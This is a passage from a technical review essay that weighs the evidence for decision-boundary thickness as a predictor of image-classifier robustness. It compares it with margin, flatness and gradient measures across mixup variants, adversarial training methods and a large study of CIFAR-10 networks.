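They report no thickness for the control. If its boundary is no thicker than ordinary mixup's, most of the gain on corrupted images is unrelated to thickness. If it is thicker, the gain fits their account, but it would still be unclear why learning to recognise pure noise thickens the boundary between classes such as cats and dogs.

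On CIFAR-100, noisy mixup lost more than it gained, at least on images nobody had attacked:

| Network | Method | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Transfer attack (%) | PGD-20, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Mixup | 78.3 | 51.3 | 37.3 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Noisy mixup | 72.2 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup | 79.3 | 53.4 | 39.7 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Noisy mixup | 75.5 | 55.5 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

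With the smaller network, it lowered accuracy on clean images by 6.1 points and raised accuracy on corrupted ones by 1.2 points. Yang and colleagues regard a loss of clean accuracy as normal for robust networks, and point out that adversarial training in the same setting reached only 57.6%. They also attribute the loss to the network's size. With a ResNet-50, the loss shrank to 3.8 points but was still larger than the gain on corrupted images.

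### How far to trust the attacks

Noisy mixup's 11.7% accuracy under PGD is an upper estimate of its robust accuracy, which may be much lower. Like noisy mixup, Fu and colleagues' label-smoothing network learned from softened labels, and its apparent robustness under PGD-20 vanished under a stronger attack. Yang and colleagues ran PGD with only one setting for each attack size and reported no results for a stronger attack such as AutoAttack.

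An attack that uses a network's own gradients should do more damage than one transferred from another network, and it does, leaving accuracy at 11.7% instead of 78.0%. The gradients therefore can't be useless. They could still be misleading for the images that survived, although an accuracy of 11.7% has little room to fall further. The accuracy under PGD is itself uncertain, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points over three runs.

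The transfer attack is even less demanding. The rise from 46.3% to 78.0% means that a noisy-mixup network shares fewer of the ResNet-110's mistakes, but an attacker with access to the network can still find mistakes with ordinary PGD in nearly nine cases out of ten.

Even if the PGD figures are reliable, the robustness is slight. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network did about four times as well under a twenty-step attack of the same size. Ordinary mixup, which produced the thickest boundaries of the three original recipes, kept an accuracy of only 2.0%. For networks without adversarial training, thickness has therefore proved useful mainly for corrupted images, if at all.

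### No method raised thickness alone

Three of the four reviewers of Yang and colleagues' paper wanted a training method that directly targets thickness. The most critical one saw only a weak connection between noisy mixup and thickness, in that the method was found to enlarge the boundary and its robustness could "somehow" be attributed to that. Another thought the theory justified mixup well but found adding the noise class "hand-wavey" and arbitrary.

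The same reviewer accepted that boundary thickness correlates with robustness, but not that it causes robustness. The experiments in ordinary training justify this caution. A recipe might make the network robust by thickening the boundary, or it might have these two effects separately, in which case thickening the boundary by some other means would not improve robustness. The comparisons would look the same in either case, because the recipe changed every time the thickness did.

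The control for noisy mixup comes closest to separating the two, because it differs from noisy mixup only in which inputs are blended together. But besides spreading out the change in confidence, noisy mixup also trains the network on noisy photographs, since a blend of 90% cat and 10% noise is a slightly noisy picture of a cat. Three of the fifteen corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are types of noise, and this training alone would help with those.

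Training two networks on the same noisy blends could separate the effect of practice from that of thickness. The labels would shift towards NONE as the noise increased for one network and stay unchanged for the other. If the shifting labels produced both a thicker boundary and better accuracy on corrupted images, the case for thickness would be much stronger, provided both networks had first been brought to the same typical score.

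### Noisy Feature Mixup

A later method comes close to the second half of this comparison. Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Feature Mixup*, combined mixup with noise but dropped the noise class. One of them, Michael Mahoney, had also worked on the thickness paper. Their method works like this:

1. Pick a layer of the network at random. The input counts as a layer.
2. Run two batches of images through the network up to that layer.
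3. Blend the resulting values, or features, in proportion λ, and blend the labels in the same proportion.
4. Multiply each blended value by a random factor near 1, and add a random number.
5. Continue to the output and update the weights as usual.

If g(x) and g(x′) are the features of the two images, steps 3 and 4 produce

(1 + σ_mult·ξ_mult) · [λ·g(x) + (1 − λ)·g(x′)] + σ_add·ξ_add

where the ξ are fresh random numbers for each value and the σ set the strength of the noise, usually 0.2 for the factor and 0.4 for the addition. For example, a blended value of 2.0 with random numbers of 0.5 and −1 becomes 1.1 × 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.8. The noise never changes the label.

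Lim and colleagues compared the method with noisy mixup on CIFAR-100, using a wide ResNet-18 and averaging over five runs. White noise adds a random number to every pixel value, and salt-and-pepper noise replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Training | Clean | White noise, 0.1 | White noise, 0.3 | Salt and pepper, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9 | 64.6 | 23.5 | 15.1 |
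| Standard with white noise added | 76.1 | 75.2 | 37.6 | 23.0 |
| Mixup | 80.3 | 72.5 | 33.4 | 16.2 |
| Noisy mixup | 78.9 | 78.6 | 46.7 | 25.9 |
| Noisy Feature Mixup | 80.9 | 80.1 | 55.3 | 34.4 |

(They also give results for CIFAR-10, but the row for noisy mixup there repeats all seven CIFAR-100 figures, including a clean accuracy of 78.9%. This is almost certainly a copying error, since Yang and colleagues had reached 94.4%.)

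Noisy Feature Mixup did better than noisy mixup in every column, without lowering clean accuracy. This is some evidence against the reasoning behind noisy mixup, which was that confidence should fall off gradually between a photograph and noise. Noisy Feature Mixup trains the network to keep its answer the same when noise is added, which should instead push the drop in confidence further from the image. That seems closer to a larger margin than to a thicker boundary. But the newer method also blends inside the network and adds noise to every blend, so its better results may have other causes.

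The paper's theory is consistent with this. For small amounts of mixing and noise, Lim and colleagues show that the noise acts like a penalty on how steeply and how unevenly the output changes with the features. For two classes and a network that already classifies its training images correctly, they show under further assumptions that the training loss is approximately an upper bound on the loss under a small ℓ2 attack. They also show that the method can increase the margin. The paper cites Yang and colleagues for the noisy-mixup baseline, but it does not use thickness in these results or in the main experiments.

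Networks trained with Noisy Feature Mixup withstood seven-step PGD attacks better than those trained with mixup or manifold mixup, which were only slightly more robust than networks given standard training. Adversarially trained networks withstood the attacks best but lost accuracy on clean images. The reservations about short PGD attacks also apply to these results.

### NoisyMix and its ingredients

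NoisyMix adds altered copies of the training images and a stability penalty to Noisy Feature Mixup. Like the earlier method AugMix, it makes the copies with random transformations, such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of colour levels. The penalty grows with the difference between the network's probabilities for a blend of two original images and its probabilities for the same blend of their altered copies.

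On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 trained with NoisyMix reached 91.2%, compared with 83.3% for Noisy Feature Mixup and 80.4% for mixup. Erichson and colleagues then took the method apart on CIFAR-100 with a different network, a Wide-ResNet-28x2:

| Ingredients | Clean (%) | CIFAR-100-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 47.4 |
| Noise | 79.1 | 49.5 |
| Feature mixing | 81.8 | 53.2 |
| Feature mixing and noise | 80.2 | 58.7 |
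| Transformations | 79.1 | 64.0 |
| Transformations and stability | 80.5 | 66.9 |
| Transformations, stability and noise | 80.9 | 66.7 |
| Transformations, stability and feature mixing | 82.1 | 69.3 |
| All four | 81.3 | 71.9 |

Noise alone adds 2.1 points and mixing alone adds 5.8, but together they add 11.3, more than the sum of the two. With the transformations and the stability penalty in place, noise has no effect unless the features are also mixed, and then it adds 2.6 points. This supports Yang and colleagues' hunch that noise is most useful when combined with mixup.

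But the transformations alone add 16.6 points, more than noise and mixing combined, and they were not derived from the argument for thick boundaries. They leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, so they would be another good test of thickness. If training with them does not thicken the boundary, thickness does not account for the most effective ingredient in the table.

Training with noise also makes a test that includes noise easier. On ImageNet-C, a corrupted set of larger photographs, NoisyMix scored 52.3% and AugMix 48.3%. Without the three noise corruptions, NoisyMix's lead shrank from 4.0 points to 1.9. Yang and colleagues report only an overall average for noisy mixup, so it is impossible to tell how much of its 5.1-point gain would remain if noise corruptions were excluded.

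Erichson and colleagues don't report boundary thickness in their main experiments and don't cite the thickness paper. They attribute NoisyMix's success to smoothness, and show on a toy problem with two input numbers that it gives the smoothest decision boundary. A smooth boundary has no sharp bends, but it can still be thin, even if it is perfectly straight.

### Augmentation and flat minima

A more recent explanation of why altered training images help looks at a network's weights instead of its boundary. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that augmentation leads training to flat minima, settings of the weights where the loss stays low even if one changes the weights slightly. Their argument has three steps:

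1. A small change to the input alters the output in the same way as some small change to the weights. Since a network has far more weights than classes, such a change to the weights always exists, at least approximately.
2. Suppose an augmentation can produce every image within some distance of each original, and the network has zero loss on all of them. By step 1, the loss must then also be zero for all sufficiently small changes to the weights.
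3. An existing theorem gives a better guarantee on new kinds of data for flat minima than for sharp ones.

Step 2 is a worst-case result, like Yang and colleagues' proposition on tilting. It guarantees a certain flatness for every network that fits the augmented data perfectly. The guarantee doesn't hold without augmentation, but ordinary training might still find a flat minimum.

The theory doesn't cover methods that change the labels, and Yoo and Yoon give mixup as an example. It therefore doesn't apply to mixup or noisy mixup, which are the main evidence for thickness in ordinary training. Yoo and Yoon mention thickness only as related work, among explanations that are empirical or limited to particular augmentations. Their theory and the thickness explanation could each be right about different methods, but nobody has compared them on the same augmented networks.

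To test their account, Yoo and Yoon trained networks with five augmentations. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix transform images or blend them with other pictures, while DeepAugment and StyleAug alter them with other neural networks. The table shows the results for CIFAR-100, with their error rates converted to accuracies. "Close copies" is the share of altered images within a distance of 0.5 from the original, and lower sharpness means a flatter minimum:

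| Training | Close copies (%) | Sharpness (PAC-Bayes measure) | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 179.92 | 64.82 | 40.95 |
| AugMix | 9.93 | 155.74 | 70.40 | 57.36 |
| RandAugment | 3.78 | 151.15 | 74.20 | 53.41 |
| PixMix | 0.12 | 136.07 | 74.68 | 64.86 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01 | 71.56 | 49.25 | 37.66 |
| StyleAug | 0.00 | 135.48 | 38.76 | 29.08 |

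The three augmentations that produce a noticeable number of close copies improved robustness, and the other two didn't, as the theory predicts. Yoo and Yoon go further and say that denser coverage brings larger gains, but PixMix has far fewer close copies than AugMix and does better on corrupted images. DeepAugment has by far the flattest minimum on this measure and the second-lowest corrupted accuracy. (On their two other measures of flatness, it is no flatter than standard training.)

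Clean accuracy predicts the ranking better than either. It orders all six networks correctly except that it swaps AugMix and RandAugment. Yoo and Yoon call the relation between clean accuracy and robustness weak, and on ImageNet it is, but in this table it is strong. Like thickness, the rival account rests on a handful of recipes that differ in many ways at once, and it has the same difficulty with clean accuracy.

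On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, PixMix lowered the error on corrupted images from 74.58% to 61.51% but raised the error under an ℓ2 attack from 57.89% to 63.57%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, so the network had not become worse overall. Such opposite changes are a problem for any single measure of robustness. Thickness measured with one fixed setting gives each network a single number. Whether the PixMix network ranks above or below the standard one on that number, the ranking will be wrong for one of the two kinds of robustness.

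## Thickness and average margin in adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training makes networks far more robust to attack than mixup or added noise does. If thickness increases with robustness, adversarially trained networks should have thicker boundaries than ordinary ones.

Yang and colleagues made this comparison only on saturated images. Strong saturation pushes pixel values towards their extremes, which removes much of the texture in a photograph but keeps the outlines. Tianyuan Zhang and Zhanxing Zhu had found in 2019 that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on texture than ordinary networks, and do better on highly saturated images. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the adversarially trained network had the thicker boundary. One reviewer had "no clue" what the measurement was supposed to mean. The measurement shows that thickness and accuracy go together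 on one kind of altered image, but not how thick the boundaries are around ordinary photographs.

No later study seems to have published that comparison, although Kim and colleagues measured thickness for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so their data could supply it. The better evidence is indirect and comes from measurements of distance to the boundary.

### Measuring distance with DeepFool

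DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's prediction. It works as follows:

1. Approximate the network near the current image by a linear classifier.
2. For every other class, take the predicted class's lead over it and divide by the length of that lead's gradient. The result is the distance to that class's boundary in the approximation.
3. Move the image to the nearest of these boundaries.
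4. If the network's prediction has changed, stop. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 2 and "frog" by 6, and the two gradients have lengths of 4 and 20. Dividing each lead by its gradient length gives distances of 0.5 and 0.3, so the attack moves toward "frog", even though its score is further behind. If the attack works on scores, temperature doesn't affect these distances.

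Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to track average margin during training on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Under ordinary training, the average margin jumped after the first pass through the data, then fell, and kept falling late in training, when accuracy hardly changed. When they replaced half of each batch with PGD examples, the average margin stayed much higher, and for the digits it was nearly twice as high as under ordinary training.

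For CIFAR-10, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, report these average distances from DeepFool:

| Network | Training | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 1.18 | 0.30 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
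| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Adversarial training moved the ResNet-50's boundary seven to eight times as far from the images in ℓ2 distance. The last row shows the opposite effect. This puzzled Garaev and colleagues, because the network had seemed fairly robust under PGD, and they question DeepFool's reliability. But DeepFool usually errs by overstating distances, so if its perturbations really changed the predictions, the boundary was at least that close. The network also classified 94% of clean images correctly, almost as many as the ordinary ResNet-18 (95%) and more than the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 (87%), so its adversarial training may have been rather weak.

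Grabinski and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks are also less confident. A more distant boundary and lower confidence both increase thickness, so adversarial training almost certainly thickens boundaries. But average margin increases too, so this gives us no reason to prefer thickness. To choose between the two measures, we have to compare adversarially trained networks with one another.

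### Sixteen settings

That is what Yang and colleagues did in their main experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Their standard setting was a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, for 400 passes through the data without any cut in the learning rate. They then varied one technique at a time:

| Technique | Values | Other settings |
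|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
| Weight decay | 0, 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.1 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 0.0000005, 0.000002, 0.000005 | Learning rate 0.1, no weight decay |
| Cutout | 4, 8, 12, 16 | Learning rate 0.1, no weight decay |
| Early stopping | After 50, 100, 200, 400 passes | Learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.0005 |

The ℓ1 penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, whereas weight decay penalises their squares. Cutout blanks out a random square in each training image, and its values here are the square's width in pixels. Stopping after 400 passes with a learning rate of 0.01 appears to duplicate the second learning-rate setting, which would leave fifteen distinct settings.

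All five regularization techniques thickened the boundary more when applied more heavily. In Yang and colleagues' scatter plots, networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller robust generalization gap.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of three recipes in ordinary training because it covers far more settings and keeps the network design and the training attack fixed. The early-stopping series is especially well controlled, since only the length of training varies. The result also covers robust test accuracy, not just the gap.

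However, Yang and colleagues included only settings that gave more than 90% accuracy on clean training images, and they had to lower the learning rate for the early-stopping series to reach that accuracy. The requirement matters because an extreme regularization penalty would make the network give all ten classes nearly equal probabilities, and its boundary would be very thick but useless. The experiment therefore shows only that thicker boundaries are better among networks that fit their training data well.

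Robust overfitting might also explain the result, since training for 400 passes gives a network plenty of time to overfit and all five techniques counteract overfitting. To check this, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment but trained every network for only 120 passes, cutting the learning rate to a tenth after 100. They used three values each for the learning rate, weight decay, the ℓ1 penalty and cutout. Rice and colleagues had found that robust test error is lowest shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, so these networks had much less time to overfit. Robustness still rose with thickness, so the relation is not confined to networks trained far too long, though Kim and colleagues did not find it across other training methods.

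### The comparison with margin

Yang and colleagues then ordered the networks by robustness and compared thickness with minimum and average margin. Only thickness distinguished the more robust networks from the less robust ones.

They estimated both kinds of margin along the direction of an attack, in effect measuring thickness with α = 0 and β = 1, then taking the smallest length for one and the mean for the other.

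The minimum margin was close to zero for every network, because some images always lie almost on the boundary and a single one is enough to bring the minimum down. This is expected, since the networks may misclassify up to a tenth of their clean training images, and Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images lie much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones.

The minimum margin can even rise as robustness falls. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, Wu and Yu (2019) trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones, a case where every distance can be calculated exactly. During training, the minimum margin rose towards that of an SVM, while the average margin fell and the smallest successful perturbations became harder to see. Wu and Yu argue that average margin is a better indicator of robustness than minimum margin.

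Thickness and average margin would have led to the same conclusion in this example. Soudry and colleagues proved that the weights of such a classifier keep growing, so its thickness, ln 7/‖w‖, keeps shrinking. Outperforming the minimum margin is therefore only modest evidence in favor of thickness, and average margin is the harder comparison.

This average margin differs from thickness only in the value of β, so Yang and colleagues raised β from 0.9 to 1.0 to see where the two measures start to behave differently. Thickness distinguished the networks over a wide range of β, but suddenly stopped doing so as β came close to 1.

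The change looks more sudden than it is because equal steps in β correspond to unequal steps in the scores. For two classes, raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 widens the band by more than the width of the usual band.

Raising β also stops making a difference beyond a certain point. Suppose a network gives a training image a confidence gap of 0.97, and the gap falls steadily towards the boundary. Once β exceeds 0.97, the image lies inside the band, and the thickness includes the whole distance from the image to the boundary. With β = 0.75, the thickness excludes the stretch near the image where the gap is above 0.75. The transition therefore suggests that the networks differ mainly in how far their high confidence extends around the training images.

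### Attacks that stop before the boundary

The length of the segments may explain why average margin did so badly. Yang and colleagues used an ℓ2 attack size of 2.0 for these networks, which caps every measured distance at about 0.4 on the original pixel scale.

A distance of 0.4 is short for a robust network. When Garaev and colleagues attacked their ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 using ℓ2 PGD with a limit of 0.5, its accuracy fell from 87% to 66%, so about three quarters of its correct predictions survived. That attack was larger than Yang and colleagues' and could end in any wrong class, whereas theirs had to reach one class chosen at random. Theirs also started from training images, on which adversarially trained networks are usually more robust than on test images. If their ResNet-18s were at all similar, most of the attacks never reached the boundary.

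Average margin would then carry little information. Suppose one network's boundary lies 3 units from a typical image and another's lies 6 units away, both on the normalized scale. A segment of length 2 ends before either boundary. If we compare the predicted class with the attack's target class, the gap stays between 0 and 1 all the way, and both networks get a margin of 2.0. (Taken literally, the definition gives both of them zero.)

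Thickness can still distinguish such networks. Along the same segment, the gap might stay above 0.75 in one network and fall below 0.75 halfway along in the other. With the target class as j, the first network has a thickness of 0 and the second a thickness of 1.0, although neither attack has reached a boundary. Thickness here measures how soon the network's confidence drops as we move away from a training image. It is hard to call that the width of a boundary, though it may well be a good indicator of overfitting.

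This reading fits a check by Yang and colleagues, who found that robustness still increased with thickness when they used attacks of size 0.6, or only about 0.12 on the original scale. Garaev and colleagues' network kept 81% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.25, so attacks half that size would rarely change its prediction. If thickness ranks robust networks correctly even when hardly any segment reaches the boundary, the ranking probably comes from confidence near the images. Reporting the share of attacks that succeeded would show whether this explanation is right.

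### The wrong class and the wrong norm

Even when the attack crosses the boundary, PGD gives only an upper bound on the distance to it, because PGD optimizes its loss within the limit instead of finding the nearest point where the prediction changes. Choosing the target class at random makes the estimate looser. For example, a cat image might lie 0.4 from the boundary with "dog" and at least 1.0 from the boundaries with the other eight classes. Its margin is 0.4, but the attack targets "dog" only one time in nine. If the overestimate is larger for some networks than for others, the ranking by average margin can change.

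DeepFool avoids the random target, but it too gives only an upper bound, which can be loose. If Garaev and colleagues used the usual pixel scale, their average ℓ∞ distance of 0.30 for the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 is too high to be right, because PGD with a limit of 0.25 cut that network's accuracy to 5%. Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking DeepFool's distances with other strong attacks or with formal methods that prove a lower bound.

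Another problem is that Yang and colleagues measured distance in ℓ2 but trained and tested the networks against ℓ∞ attacks. A linear classifier shows how much this can matter. The ℓ2 distance from a point to its boundary is the size of the score divided by ‖w‖. The ℓ∞ distance is the size of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Compare two classifiers on 3,072 pixel values:

| Weights | ℓ2 distance at a score of 0.5 | ℓ∞ distance at a score of 0.5 |
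|---|---|---|
| 1 on one pixel value, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.018 on every pixel value | 0.5 | 0.009 |

The ℓ2 distances are equal, but an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, or about 0.031, fools only the second classifier. Both classifiers have the same ‖w‖, so the linear formula gives them the same thickness.

Garaev and colleagues' ResNet-50s show a milder version of this. Of the ℓ2-trained and ℓ∞-trained networks, each has the larger distance in the norm it was trained on, so which looks more robust depends on the norm. However, Mickisch and colleagues found that training against ℓ∞ attacks also increased ℓ2 distances.

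Yang and colleagues measured both thickness and margin along ℓ2 segments, so using the wrong norm can't explain why thickness did better. But they never tested average ℓ∞ distance, the kind of margin most relevant to the attack.

### Training images and test images

Yang and colleagues measured the distance from training images to the decision boundary, but they wanted to predict robustness on test images. Mickisch and colleagues found no significant difference in this distance between the two sets under ordinary training. The distances must differ in adversarially trained networks that overfit, because a large robust generalization gap means that a much larger share of training images than of test images is too far from the boundary for the attack to push across it.

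The two networks in the earlier example have robust accuracies of 90% and 58% on training images but 50% and 52% on test images. The first probably has the larger average margin on the training images, although the second is slightly more robust on new ones. Ranking the networks by this margin would therefore probably put them in the wrong order, even if the distances were exact rather than estimated with an attack.

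Thickness is less affected by this problem. A network that has overfitted its training images tends to be very confident around them, which shortens the measured low-confidence part. Thickness was measured on the same images as average margin and still ranked the networks by test robustness, which supports its use as a predictor.

Another problem is that average margin can grow without any gain in robust accuracy. Once a correctly classified image is more than 8/255 from the boundary in ℓ∞, a larger distance raises the average but doesn't change robust accuracy at that limit. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that adversarial training enlarges the margin along adversarial directions by more than robustness requires, and that the excess affects more images as the training attack gets larger. The boundary can then move into regions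 that contain natural images of other classes, which may reduce clean accuracy.

### Which claim survives

Yang and colleagues' experiment supports a narrow claim about ResNet-18s that had standard adversarial training and fit their training data well. Among these networks, thickness predicts test robustness better than average margin does when both estimates come from the same short ℓ2 attacks on training images. This may be useful in practice, because the two measures take the same amount of compute.

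Yang and colleagues' broader claim, that margin can't distinguish levels of robustness, does not follow from a margin estimated in this way. DeepFool, which at least searches for the nearest boundary, gave much larger average margins for most of the adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. But telling adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones is easier than ranking fifteen similar networks, and nobody seems to have run DeepFool or a similar attack on a set like theirs.

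Researchers have also trained networks to increase margin, which gives it a kind of support that thickness lacks. Wu and Yu added a reward for average margin to the training loss. The reward counts only correctly classified images and caps each distance so that a few images far from the boundary can't dominate the average. Exact distances are infeasible to compute for neural networks, so they maximised a lower bound instead, and robustness improved on two standard datasets. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2020) interpret adversarial training itself as maximising either a lower or an upper bound on the margins. Their own method increases margins directly, and they report that it works on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 against both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

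These methods change more than the average margin, so a larger margin may not be the only cause of the improvement. But they come much closer than any work on thickness to the causal test the reviewer asked for.

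## Thickness against simpler measures across more than 1,300 networks

Yang and colleagues' evidence on adversarial training comes from about fifteen networks that shared one design and one training attack. A useful measure should also work when networks differ in other ways. Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, for which they computed thickness and sixteen other measures. They varied eight choices:

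| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Network design | ResNet-18, Wide-ResNet-28-10, Wide-ResNet-34-10 |
| Training method | Ordinary, standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART |
| Attack steps during training | 1, 10 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | No, yes |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 |
| Random cropping and flipping | No, yes |
| Extra training images | No, yes |
| Early stopping | No, yes |

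Adversarial weight perturbation shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss before computing each update. All combinations would give 1,536 networks, but 192 would be duplicates because ordinary training has no attack steps to vary.

Weight decay and the learning-rate schedule were the same throughout. Early stopping is the only one of the five techniques varied by Yang and colleagues that appears in the table. The study therefore tests whether thickness still works as a measure of robustness when networks differ in new ways.

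### TRADES and MART

Standard adversarial training uses only attacked images. TRADES instead trains on the clean image and adds a penalty for instability:

TRADES loss = L(x, y) + c · [ the maximum over allowed δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant c sets the weight of the penalty. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 70% on the clean image and 65% under attack, the penalty is small, even though the network is not very confident in either case.

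MART trains on the attacked image and also penalises the probability of the strongest wrong class, which directly raises the probability margin. It adds a stability penalty like the one in TRADES, multiplied by 1 minus the correct class's probability on the clean image. This gives more weight to images that are hard for the network. The weight is 0.8 when the correct class gets 20% and 0.1 when it gets 90%.

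The three methods reward different levels of confidence, and thickness depends on confidence. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which TRADES and standard adversarial training produced similar robustness but very different probability margins.

### Kendall's τ and Simpson's paradox

To compare two rankings of the same networks, Kendall's τ looks at every pair of networks:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

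Suppose four networks have thicknesses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and robust generalization gaps of 40, 30, 35 and 20 points. The thicker network has the smaller gap in five of the six pairs and the larger gap in the other, so τ is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. A τ of −0.5 means that the thicker network has the smaller gap in three quarters of the pairs, and a τ of 0 means that it does in half of them, as expected by chance. If Yang and colleagues are right, τ between thickness and the gap should be clearly negative.

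Pooling different kinds of networks can hide a relation that holds within each kind. This is Simpson's paradox, and six invented networks are enough to produce it:

| Training method | Thickness | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 30, 25, 20 |
| B | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 45, 40, 35 |

Within each method, thicker boundaries always go with smaller gaps, so τ is −1. But every network from method B has a thicker boundary and a larger gap than every network from method A. Of the 15 pairs in the pooled set, the network with the thicker boundary has the larger gap in 9 and the smaller gap in 6, so τ is 0.2.

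Earlier work on ordinary training changed one choice at a time, computed τ within each small set of otherwise identical networks, and averaged the results. When Kim and colleagues did the same, the averages for thickness ranged from −0.17 to 0.07, with standard deviations from 0.45 to 1.00. They attribute the large deviations to the gap's sensitivity to the training setup, but some of the scatter comes from the small size of the sets. For example, changing the number of attack steps from one to ten compares only two networks at a time, and τ for two networks can only be 1 or −1 unless they tie.

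They therefore added the opposite calculation, which holds one choice fixed and lets the other seven vary. This makes the sets of networks much larger and can show whether a measure works only for a certain training method or design.

### Results for the robust generalization gap

The most important simpler measures here are the probability margin and the input-gradient norm. The probability margin is averaged over either clean or attacked training images. The input-gradient norm is the average length of the gradient of the loss with respect to a clean training image, and it measures how fast the loss changes when the image changes slightly.

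The table gives τ between each measure and the gap. The second column covers only networks whose average loss on attacked training images is at most 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 22% for the correct class. For the last column, Kim and colleagues grouped networks whose losses on attacked training images differ by at most 0.1, then averaged τ over the groups.

| Measure | All networks | Attacked training loss at most 1.5 | Similar attacked training loss |
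|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Loss, attacked images | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.12 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.35 |
| Path norm (a measure of weight size) | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Probability margin, clean images | 0.24 | 0.63 | −0.02 |
| Thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 | 0.06 |

Thickness comes last in the first two columns and is close to zero in the third. None of the other measures takes more computation than thickness, and some take less. The clean probability margin takes one run of the network per image, and the input-gradient norm takes one gradient computation. Thickness takes ten gradient computations for the attack, followed by many runs of the network along the segment.

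Networks with larger probability margins have larger gaps, and networks whose loss is more sensitive to the input have smaller ones. These signs may look wrong, but overfitting explains both. A network that has overfitted its training images is almost certain about them, so its margin is large. Its loss on them is close to zero and hardly changes for nearby inputs.

A linear classifier shows the second effect exactly. If it gives the correct class the probability p, the gradient of the loss has length

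(1 − p) · ‖w‖

and this shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. The formula also shows that the input-gradient norm is as exposed to the steepness objection as thickness is. With ‖w‖ = 20 and a score of 10, the gradient has a length of 0.0009. At a temperature of 10, its length is 0.54, although every prediction is the same. The success of this measure therefore can't be due to independence from confidence.

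### When thickness works

Kim and colleagues attribute the overall correlation of −0.02 to the mix of training methods. Yang and colleagues had studied only standard adversarial training, and Kim and colleagues also found what they call a strong correlation within that method. The correlation disappeared when they included networks trained with TRADES and MART.

"Strong" overstates the correlation. The paper plots τ for each of the four training methods without printing the values, but their average is −0.17 and their standard deviation is 0.15, so none of them can be below about −0.44. This means that even among networks with standard adversarial training, the thicker one had the smaller gap in at most 72% of pairs.

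When Kim and colleagues held the training method fixed among networks with low attacked training loss, τ averaged −0.61 with a standard deviation of only 0.03, so thickness worked about equally well for each method represented there. The trouble seems to come less from TRADES and MART themselves than from networks that never learned to withstand attacks on their training images.

Under a PGD attack of 8/255, ordinary networks misclassify almost all training and test images, so the gap between their training and test accuracy is close to zero. They probably also have thin boundaries, so each one counts against thickness when compared with an adversarially trained network that has a thicker boundary and a larger gap. About a quarter of all pairs match an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, which is enough to cancel a moderate relation among the rest.

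Training against one-step attacks can produce a similar failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand the one-step attack but not PGD. Half of the adversarially trained networks in the study used one-step attacks. When Kim and colleagues held the number of steps fixed, τ averaged −0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.23. With only two settings, τ must have been well below zero for one and close to zero for the other. They don't report which is which, but catastrophic overfitting would make the one-step networks more likely to be the ones with τ well below zero.

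Early stopping splits the networks even more sharply. When networks are grouped by whether they used it, τ averages −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so thickness must have had a positive τ in one half of the networks and a negative τ in the other. This is plausibly because thickness mainly detects overfitting, and early stopping removes most of it.

Yang and colleagues required their networks to fit the training data well. Under a similar condition, their result on thickness holds for new training methods, larger designs and other training choices. But the simpler measures improve under the same condition and still outperform thickness.

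In the last column of the table, which compares networks with similar attacked training loss, thickness has no relation to the gap. Its success in the second column may therefore come largely from tracking that loss. The two columns are not exactly comparable, because only the second is restricted to losses of at most 1.5. Input-gradient norm still has a τ of −0.35 in the last column.

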